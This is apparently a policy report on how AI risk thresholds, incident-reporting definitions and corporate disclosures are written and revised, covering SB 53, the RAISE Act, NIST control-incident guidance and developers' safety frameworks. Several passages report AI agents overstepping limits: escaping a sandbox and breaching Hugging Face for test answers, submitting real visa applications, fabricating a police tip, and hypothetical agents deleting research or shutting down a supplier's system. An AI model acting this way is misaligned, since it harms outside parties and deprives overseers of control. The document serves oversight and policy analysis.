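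The study wouldn't show that the risk was unacceptable, or even that the model had manipulated anyone in the code's sense. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A good argument for giving to charity persuades people without distorting their behaviour or beliefs. To connect the result to the risk the code describes, an assessor would also need evidence about deception and about whether someone could use the model on that scale.

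The result would not trigger anything under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework does include manipulation, but OpenAI describes its approach to it as exploratory and has set no levels for it. California's list doesn't mention persuasion, but it does include theft by false pretence. An unsupervised agent could therefore qualify if it cheated people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident, but not if it raised the same sum through honest persuasion.

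OpenAI sets no levels because it argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. This argument has some merit. A laboratory study can measure whether a model changes people's minds, but an influence campaign also needs accounts, an audience and a way past the platforms' moderators. Monitoring can catch those parts of a campaign.

But monitoring detects a campaign only once it has begun, and some of the state-run campaigns described earlier left no signal in any developer's systems. A developer that tested a new model before release would learn how much monitoring it needs. The two methods provide different evidence, and OpenAI could use both.

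### Financial and double materiality

US securities law bases risk disclosure on what matters to investors. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, must describe their material risks in public filings. Under this standard, called financial materiality, a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

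Under the alternative, impact materiality, a company discloses risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it money. Double materiality requires a company to disclose both these risks and risks to its own finances. EU sustainability reporting already uses double materiality, although none of the ten topics in its standards is specifically about AI.

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $300 billion sells a faulty scoring system that costs 20,000 people $5,000 each, or $100 million in total. If one in 50 victims claims compensation, the company pays $2 million, less than a thousandth of one percent of its revenue. Investors can sensibly ignore that, so the risk is not financially material. Under impact materiality, the company would have to consider the full $100 million.

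Supporters of financial materiality reply that harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If they are right, investors and victims need much the same information, and a separate requirement to disclose harm to others would add little. Researchers can check this against what companies have disclosed.

### What companies disclosed about 1,901 incidents

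In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. They used language models, with human checks on samples, to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk.

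For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately. It had disclosed the risk both before and after in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only before in seven. The researchers call the other 950 incidents, half of the total, "missed" because the company disclosed the risk neither before nor after.

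Two incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet had warned in its filings of the type of risk seen in the Gemini case, but it did not mention the type seen in the Turkish case in either the filing before it or the one after.

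The pattern was similar across companies. They disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and vulnerability to attack), but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms (harms to the information people rely on, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power). They missed all 65 incidents involving harm to the information ecosystem and 62 of the 64 involving disinformation or surveillance.

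A company that lists many risks will have warned of some of its incidents by luck. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. They actually warned of 62% and 1%. Companies therefore did only slightly better than chance on system failures, and they warned of social system harms far less often than chance would predict.

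Even when companies disclosed a risk, many described it as a danger to themselves. In 245 of 383 disclosed incidents concerning the safety and failures of AI systems, companies named only themselves as victims in the relevant warnings. Companies also rarely acknowledged that a risk had already caused harm, and they reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

Disclosure has improved overall, with the missed share falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discriminatory or toxic content that demeans groups of people, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since, but for social system harms it fell only from 99% to 96%.

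Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. Someone who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but no single person has a claim for the decline of public debate. This explanation fits the figures, but the study measured disclosures rather than costs, so a missing warning may mean either that the harm cost the company nothing or that the company failed to disclose a cost. Large companies may also leave out risks because one failure is too small to matter to their investors. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple before only 12 of 72.

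The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The researchers also looked only at sentences that named AI or an AI system, together with the sentences on either side. If a social media company warned about misinformation on its platform without mentioning AI nearby, the warning would not be counted. Some of the missed social harms may therefore have appeared elsewhere in the filings. A company whose filings missed an incident also did not necessarily break the law, because it may have been right that the risk was immaterial to investors.

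### How the categories change the result

The finding that companies missed half the incidents depends on what counts as the same type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with broader categories:

| What counts as disclosing the risk | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning about the same one of 24 types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
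| A warning about the same one of seven broad domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| A warning about any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The broad domains combine harms that affect different people. One includes both false information and damage to the information ecosystem, so a warning that a chatbot may give inaccurate answers counts as a warning about the loss of independent news outlets. This gives companies too much credit in a study of whose harm they consider, so the 24 types are a better choice. But the 26% figure is the clearest, because it covers incidents for which the companies had mentioned no AI harm at all in their filings.

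Narrower categories would instead raise the share of incidents counted as missed. The researchers examined 94 incidents for which companies had disclosed the risk both before and after the incident. In 46 of them, the main language model classified the earlier warning as describing the harm for the same kind of system or use. Most of the others matched only a general warning, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed". If that sample is typical, requiring a specific warning would raise the missed share to roughly 73% of all incidents.

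The same incidents and filings can therefore support a headline figure from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. The comparison between kinds of harm is more reliable, because companies missed social system harms more often than system failures at all three levels in the table, though the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 13.

### Whether double materiality would help

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that financial materiality is not enough. They propose adding impact materiality, or having public authorities impose fines that turn harm to the public into a financial risk. Fines have the advantage of appealing to investors' own interests. Under the EU AI Act, they can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. But fines help only if a law forbids the harm and someone enforces that law.

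One objection to double materiality is that securities filings exist to protect investors, and long lists of social harms could make the filings less useful to them. Other laws can protect the public, but they may not produce public information. The AI Act, for example, requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

There is some evidence that publishing safety information in financial filings changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in these filings. Injuries in a mine are much easier to count than damage to public debate, so double materiality would probably work better for wrongful arrests or faulty benefit decisions than for disinformation.

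### Arguments for and against a high severity floor

The main argument for a high floor is that a safety team that has to assess every way a chatbot might upset someone will have less time to work on pandemic risks. OpenAI says it chose its floor so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A catastrophe is also hard to learn from afterwards, whereas courts and regulators can respond to smaller harms as they occur.

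A short list of risks is also more manageable, because testers can build good evaluations for three or four dangers but probably not for 40. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a narrow definition of risk limits the work for larger ones too. Thresholds measured in deaths and dollars leave less to argue about than phrases like "significant impact" or "society as a whole".

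This last advantage is limited because a definition of risk concerns harm that hasn't happened yet. People can count 50 deaths after an explosion, but they can disagree for years about whether a model could cause that many. They disputed whether the Hugging Face breach demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe even though the definition in use gave exact figures.

Setting a high minimum for the harm a single event must cause can also exclude the danger that does more harm in total. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people means 50 expected deaths a year, while a faulty medical chatbot that causes 300 separate deaths a year does six times as much harm. If the chance of the attack is 10%, it is the worse danger, at 500 expected deaths a year. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, which is a reason to study both dangers rather than exclude one by definition.

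The effect of leaving out harms below the threshold depends largely on whether another institution deals with them. Courts and medical regulators can act on a dangerous chatbot, even if they act late. Fewer institutions can act on manipulation of public opinion. It is missing from California's list and from OpenAI's tracked categories, and companies almost never list disinformation as a risk of their AI in securities filings. The EU code requires developers to assess manipulation, but only if they have signed the code.

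A developer could require a high level of potential harm before taking its most drastic steps, such as halting development, and a lower level before measuring a risk and publishing the results. OpenAI's Research Categories already work partly this way. They cover capabilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI promises to develop better tests for them and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Persuasion would have fitted there, and OpenAI could have kept measuring it without committing to delay a release.

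## How definitions are justified, disputed and changed

Some of the figures in these definitions come from bargaining rather than analysis. California's bill originally set the minimum death toll for a catastrophe at 100. At a hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, where that figure came from. "We had to pick a number," his communications director recalled to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. On 5 September 2025, legislators lowered the figure to 50, so the definition now covers more events, but the same amendments removed other events from the duty to report.

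### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024. It applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to put safety protocols and a shutdown method in place before training a model. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and outside auditors would have checked their compliance.

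SB 1047 also had its own definition of an incident. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Critical harms included mass casualties and $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The four qualifying forms of event included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a critical failure of the developer's controls.

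Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Eight Californian members of Congress had told him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. He gave different reasons in his veto message, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might become just as dangerous. He also thought the bill put strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but did not object to the bill's definition of an incident.

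SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still has the first fault he criticised. It applies only to models above the same computing threshold, and its heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that small companies can also build powerful models, as China's DeepSeek has done.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's law on similar grounds. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next. If someone released such a worm, a law that covers only the developers of the largest models might not require anyone to report it. Matias and Zhang would instead choose which systems to cover based on how independently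 the systems act, where people use them and which tools they control.

### How stolen weights dropped out of SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked academics and other experts to advise the state. Their June 2025 report recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The Assembly committee used this recommendation to justify the bill's list of catastrophic risks, arguing that each would have required expert knowledge before the most advanced models existed.

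The experts also recommended requiring developers to report adverse events and letting users report them voluntarily, a combination they said "maximally grows the evidence base". The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was closer to this advice than the final law was. It would have required developers to report the theft or unauthorised modification of a model's weights if this could lead to safety risks. The September amendments limited this requirement to cases in which someone died or was injured.

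The public record contains only a general reason for this change. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The San Francisco Public Press reported that the amendments followed talks involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the outlet asked Wiener's office who had wanted each edit and why, a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer. The trade groups' remaining objections, as printed in the committee's analysis, concerned the 15-day deadline, the fines and the protection of confidential information.

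Under the final text, a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights until somebody has been hurt, a requirement that is hard to justify on safety grounds. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that a thief with full control of the weights can train away the model's safeguards. The harm may come a year later, in another country, from a model that nobody can trace to the theft. A report made only after an injury comes too late to help prevent it.

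Thefts of the most advanced models should be rare, so the usual worry about too many reports hardly applies. The trade groups argued more persuasively that spies and criminals might target a state office that holds sensitive information about AI companies. But under SB 53, developers already send that office confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

### New York adopts California's wording

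New York kept a broader test for longer. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 required an incident to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill listed the theft or escape of a model among the events that could provide such evidence. A spokesman for the bill's author in the state Senate said it could include "events that haven't yet led to harm".

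On 5 September 2025, legislators added a requirement for an injury, which made the two states' bills differ in how they defined critical incidents. The Assembly committee in Sacramento nevertheless wrote on 11 September that the definitions were similar.

New York later replaced its test with essentially the Californian definition. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the law as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. A company operating in both states benefits from having a single definition. But New York also adopted a compromise made in California for which nobody had publicly given a specific reason. Illinois has done the same.

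Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, and nobody has been hurt yet:

| Text | What makes a theft of weights reportable | Must the developer report this one? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A demonstrably increased risk of critical harm | Yes, if it raised that risk |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | A possible safety risk | Yes |
| SB 53, as signed | Death or bodily injury | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Yes, if it raised that risk |
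| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially as in California | No |

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". One of these was the duty to report incidents. The agents left their sandbox without being asked, and OpenAI's containment failed, so the breach fits at least two of the bill's four forms of incident. SB 1047 had no exception for evaluations and did not require a model to deceive its developer.

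The breach would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. This requirement resembles the part of SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to apply. OpenAI could have argued that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure and that the breach only revealed an existing risk. The attorney general could have answered that agents that would break into one company for test answers might also break into a power company. The attorney general's argument seems better, particularly since SB 1047's damage threshold was half of SB 53's, so Wiener is probably right, though OpenAI would have had grounds to disagree.

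The bill's other duties would have applied before anything went wrong. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group whose sister organisation sponsored SB 53, said the state could by now have required companies to undergo audits and take measures against a loss of control. Nobody can know whether these would have prevented the breach, since OpenAI believed its sandbox was sealed and an auditor might have believed it too.

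Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim, so he had an interest in being proved right. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the letter, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

### The state's defence and GovAI's reply

California's Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 by saying that legislators had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is reasonable, since the state's emergency office has little need to know when an OpenAI employee clicks on a fraudulent link. But most critics want the law to cover a much smaller group of events, those in which an AI system escapes its developer's control.

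Newsom's office added that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". When he signed it, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) had said that the state's Department of Technology would recommend updates every year. Under the law, the department reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to report but not what counts as a critical safety incident. The annual review could therefore go as planned and leave the clause that excluded the breach unchanged.

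The power to change definitions also weakened as the bill progressed. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the final law the department can only advise the Legislature through an annual review. In his order after the breach, Newsom went beyond this review by asking agencies how to extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents.

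*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, recommends that lawmakers widen the definition so that developers must also report near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports, but Kara points out that the public learned of the recent breakouts from independent researchers, companies that agents had breached, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, not through those requirements.

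A wider definition would bring in more reports without making them more informative. The brief's other recommendations therefore deal with what happens around a report:

- Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Developers should make it easier to trace an agent's actions back to it, and the law should specify which data they have to preserve.
- Governments should try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect a company from some of the consequences of reporting early and candidly.
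- Developers should plan how to fix failures, and someone should check that they do it and share the lessons with the industry.

The Hugging Face breach supports the case for independent investigation. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another research nonprofit, look into the agents' behaviour, but only between 26 June and 13 July, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Even if the law had required a report of the breach, the state's short form might not have revealed any of the missing information.

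The proposal for safe harbours responds to the risk that incident reports will be used against the companies that file them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report, with details of what failed and what engineers knew, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A wider definition would increase this risk because companies would have to report more near misses, creating more evidence against themselves. But if a safe harbour is too generous, companies could use early reports to escape liability for real negligence, which may be why GovAI suggests a pilot first.

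### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

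The State Department counted 19 applications in August and one in May. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August applications to 2025, which other accounts do not confirm. If that date is right, the August applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

In a separate test on 18 July, a Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder. The model made up a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. Anthropic said the model appeared to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. The company discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later.

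Anthropic found most of these cases because it had changed what it was looking for. Its review began in July with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was meant to be off, so it would not have turned up a form-filling exercise. The company then extended the review to tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. It first searched these for incidents as serious as the summer's break-ins and found none. It found the others only when it looked for less serious cases, in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended. A developer's working definition of what to search for can therefore keep an event from being found as effectively as a legal definition can.

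Anthropic told officials about the visa applications on 8 October. The next day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said AI companies had to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm, and that this process was "not optional". President Donald Trump had created the force five days earlier to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he has told the government to call "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

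The demand is broad, but it does not make clear what counts as an incident. Hoefer says the force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users getting a model to ignore its restrictions). People manage small jailbreaks of popular chatbots all the time, so a company that took the demand literally might have to report constantly. A company that reported only what it considered serious could report almost nothing and still claim to have complied.

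UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios, adds that the statement did not specify any sanctions or how the government would check compliance. In mid-September, CNA had explained that no general federal rule required AI developers to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days, but only after deciding that it is material to investors, and twenty unprocessed visa applications would be unlikely to meet that test.

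At its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. That process may eventually supply the missing definition.

### A federal definition based on control

On 16 October, NIST, the federal institute for technical standards, issued voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents. It wrote them with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the document's definition of an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or to keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that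 did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

This definition doesn't require harm, so an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, as does the case of the agents that wrote messages on the German wiki when they were only supposed to read websites. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too. The only real doubt about them is whether they are "significant", a word that could exclude an agent that edits one file it was told to leave alone.

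The definition of a control incident leaves out events that other texts would include. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, a patient may die even though the chatbot broke through no control. The definition also leaves out a person's theft of a model's weights, because the thief is not an AI agent acting without instructions. National records of control incidents and EU records of serious incidents could therefore have few events in common, even if every company reported honestly to both.

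The word "uninstructed" also excludes some attacks, because the document treats an action as instructed if it came from "any adversarial source". That includes a prompt injection, a command that an attacker hides in text an agent will read. The emailed attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier would therefore not count as a control incident. An executive at the security firm Mitiga criticised this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that the document is written from the laboratories' point of view. He also counted about 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by agents from four developers between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

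Hoefer defends excluding attacks on the grounds that an agent obeying an attacker is a different problem from an agent overstepping by itself. That is a good reason for researchers to record the two separately, but not for leaving attacks out of the first report, since a company may need weeks of investigation to learn whether an agent read a hidden command. A reporting form could include both and let the company fill in the cause later.

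NIST's terms are still changing. NIST's slides *AI incident response sketching problem space* proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for "AI-induced incidents", which required harm from an AI system's use or failure. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and may add a second part on misuse and malfunction. The agency may therefore end up with one definition based on control for agents in training and another based on possible harm for everything else.

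The practices create no legal duty, but the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. The lawyers also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that ignored a control incident could then have to explain to a court why it had disregarded the government's advice.

### Changes to developers' thresholds

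A developer that changes a capability threshold usually has a stake in the result, because it also runs the tests and wants to release the model, whereas legislators who change a definition rarely have such a stake.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has amended it since. The 2025 version had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. By the summer of 2026, the policy used a single test of acceleration, a sustained doubling in the rate of progress. A model that could do everything an entry-level researcher does, but made progress only 1.5 times as fast, would have crossed the lower threshold in the 2025 policy but would not cross the current one.

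The current test is more closely related to the danger that worries people, which depends on how fast AI improves, not whose job it does. But Anthropic gave up the earlier warning that the previous test offered. The policy also dropped its threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons and added one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, so the changes did not only loosen it.

Anthropic's rewording of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, is more suspicious because it came only two weeks before the finding on Mythos 5, when tests of that model were probably well advanced. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it may have been one, but the new wording is also the main reason the model fell below the threshold.

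A company can also change what a rule requires without editing it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex described earlier, OpenAI may well have meant from the start that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. But the text was ambiguous and the company explained its reading only after the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it adopted that reading later to justify the release.

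When OpenAI chose safeguards for Astra and judged them sufficient, its framework did not specify the safeguards that a Critical model needs. If the next version does, OpenAI would not be changing an existing standard, but nobody could use the new one to check whether the Astra decision was right.

### Telling a correction from a moved goalpost

People who write definitions need to be able to correct them. Anthropic was probably right to stop treating a model's ability to copy itself as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and a rule against all changes would have kept that trigger in place. Outsiders can instead ask when a definition changed, what reason was given, and how earlier results would be classified under the new version.

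The timing of a change is the easiest thing to check. If a company changes a threshold before it tests a model, it cannot have chosen the wording to suit the result. California's legislators narrowed SB 53 ten months before the Hugging Face breach, so they cannot have chosen the wording to suit that incident. Anthropic changed CB-2 before publication but probably not before testing, so the date alone does not rule out that it chose the wording to suit the results.

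Changing a definition after a result can still be right. Newsom asked how to extend SB 53 because the breach had exposed a gap in it, which is a legitimate reason. But a late change needs a stronger justification, which should identify what the old wording got wrong, ideally with a case that it misclassified. "To address opposition concerns" fails this standard because it identifies who wanted the change but not why the new wording was better. Anthropic's statement that its new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" is more relevant, but it gives no example of a model that the old wording would have misclassified.

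California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer does not have to show what difference the change makes to any model.

Applying the old and new versions of a test to the same results would show whether the revision changes the outcome. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of 50 questions. Its new model answers 32 correctly, or 64%. The developer then removes ten questions it considers faulty, nine of which the model had answered correctly. The model's score falls to 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, and it no longer needs the safeguards.

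Outsiders could check whether this correction was fair by rescoring the previous model, which had scored 28 out of 50, or 56%. If it had answered eight of the removed questions correctly, its score would fall to 50%. That is about the same drop as the newer model's, as one would expect if the questions were simply too easy. But if it had answered only four correctly, its score would rise to 60%, and it would need the safeguards even though the newer model, which had originally scored higher, would not.

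That pattern would suggest, but not prove, that the developer had chosen which questions to remove by looking at the new model's answers. The new model's training data might have contained leaked answers to those ten questions, in which case removing them was correct. The developer would then have to produce evidence of the leak.

For CB-2, Anthropic could have stated in a paragraph whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording. If it would not have, the change made no difference to that model and critics could drop the subject. If it would have, readers would know that the finding depended on the new wording and could judge Anthropic's reasons for it.

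The same method works for incident laws. Suppose California widens its definition and the number of reports rises from three in one year to 40 in the next. If officials also count how many of the 40 would have qualified under the old definition and find four, then the wider definition accounts for the other 36. Without that second count, a newspaper could accurately say that reported incidents had risen more than thirteenfold, but readers would not know that the new definition caused most of the rise.

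## What disclosures would show which definition was used

Officials can count past events again under a new definition only if somebody kept a record of the events that did not qualify under the old one. People outside a company need the same record to assess its claim that it had no reportable incidents, or that its model is below a threshold. The company should already have much of this information, because its staff needed it to reach that finding.

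### What an outsider needs

Readers need the definition's text, version and effective date. Without the version, they can't tell whether a fall in incidents means that models became safer or that a clause became narrower. They also need any clause on scope. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers externally deployed models but covers internal use only "in some cases" involving models that get around oversight. If readers find no internal accident in documents published under this framework, they can't conclude that none happened.

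Readers also need to know how many events or test runs the staff examined, and how they chose them. A company can report that it found nothing whether it searched ten million runs or none, but the report is informative only if it searched. Without the number examined, nobody can calculate a rate. The selection method matters because a search for serious break-ins won't turn up a stray visa application, as Anthropic found when it widened its review.

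A count of excluded events, sorted by the clause that excluded them, lets readers tell whether little went wrong or the definition excluded most of what went wrong. Without this count, legislators can't predict how many more events an amended definition would cover. An event can fail several clauses, as the ten events at the invented company showed, so the count has to record every clause that each event fails.

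For a capability threshold, readers need the baseline and the decision rule. Suppose a developer states that its model gives beginners "no meaningful uplift" after a trial in which 12 of 60 beginners succeeded with the model and seven of 60 succeeded with only the internet. The difference is eight percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −5 to +21. If the threshold were ten points, the finding would again depend on the burden of proof. With the counts and the rule, readers could check the finding or apply a stricter rule, but from the statement alone they couldn't tell whether the control group had used an older model.

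Borderline cases show how a developer applies vague words. Two developers may each report three serious incidents under the same law, even though one counts any night in hospital as serious harm and the other counts only lasting injuries. Readers can compare the totals only if both developers describe the cases that nearly qualified.

Readers will assume that evaluators agreed unless the company discloses dissent. A finding that four of nine evaluators rejected is weaker evidence than a unanimous one, and the dissenters' reasons would show which test to repeat. Who made the final decision also matters, since an executive may have overruled all nine.

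### A sample record

Suppose a law makes an event reportable only if a model acted against its instructions or permissions (the control clause), the event affected someone outside the company (the outsider clause), and it caused an injury or a loss above $1 million (the harm clause).

A developer could publish one sentence for July to September: "We had no reportable incidents." Or it could publish an entry that begins by naming the law and the version in force since 1 January. The entry states that the company carried out 2 million test runs and internal tasks in those months, and that it did not search customers' use. An automated filter flagged 5,000 runs, and staff read all of them. They also read 3,000 of the other runs, chosen at random, and found nothing. The flagged runs contained 12 events:

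| Events | What happened | Clauses failed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Agents got around restrictions on the company's own systems, with losses under $10,000 each | Outsider, harm | Safety team |
| 3 | Agents opened files on other organisations' computers without permission, with losses under $50,000 each | Harm | Safety team |
| 2 | Agents followed a faulty instruction and overloaded an outside website, with losses under $20,000 each | Control, harm | Safety team |
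| 1 | An agent disobeyed an instruction and deleted the company's own research, which cost $1.4 million to redo | Outsider | Head of research |
| 1 | An agent shut down a supplier's ordering system without permission, at a cost of between $600,000 and $1.3 million | Harm (borderline) | General counsel, with one of three reviewers dissenting |

The one-sentence version is true, but the longer entry lets a legislator work out how changing the definition would change the number of reports. Deleting the harm clause would add four reports, deleting the outsider clause would add one, and deleting the control clause would add none. Lowering the minimum loss to $500,000 would add the supplier's case. If the company had checked the clauses in the order control, outsider, harm and recorded only the first one each event failed, it would have counted two events under control, six under outsider and four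 under harm. The outsider clause would then seem to matter most, although deleting it adds only one report.

Readers can also see weaknesses in the entry. The head of research ruled on an accident in the research department, which is a conflict of interest. Finding no events in a random sample of 3,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.12%, or about 2,450 missed events among the runs that nobody read. So the company found twelve events, but far more could have happened. It could test how often its filter misses incidents by planting 50 staged ones among the runs. If the filter caught 45, readers would know that it misses roughly one in ten incidents like the staged ones.

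### What developers promise in writing

The study of 12 safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues also measured how much information of this kind companies commit to providing. It scored each framework on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. Each score was one of seven values, from 0% if the framework did not mention the practice to 100% if it met the highest standard. A statement that a company "may" do something scored lower than a statement that it "will". Two researchers drafted the scores and two others reviewed them. The study publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check them.

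Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its peers would score 51%, so most could promise much more without inventing anything. Several criteria correspond closely to what an outsider needs:

| What the framework should contain | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasons for leaving out a type of risk | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% |
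| Thresholds with measurable quantities | Eight of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Sharing of test results | From 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest |
| Repetition of tests by outsiders | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Anthropic 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, eight others 10% or less |
| Freedom for outside evaluators to report without interference | All 12 scored 0% |

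The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. The study discloses that the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology group that came third. Some scores are out of date because Anthropic and others have since rewritten their frameworks. A written promise is also weak evidence of practice. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them.

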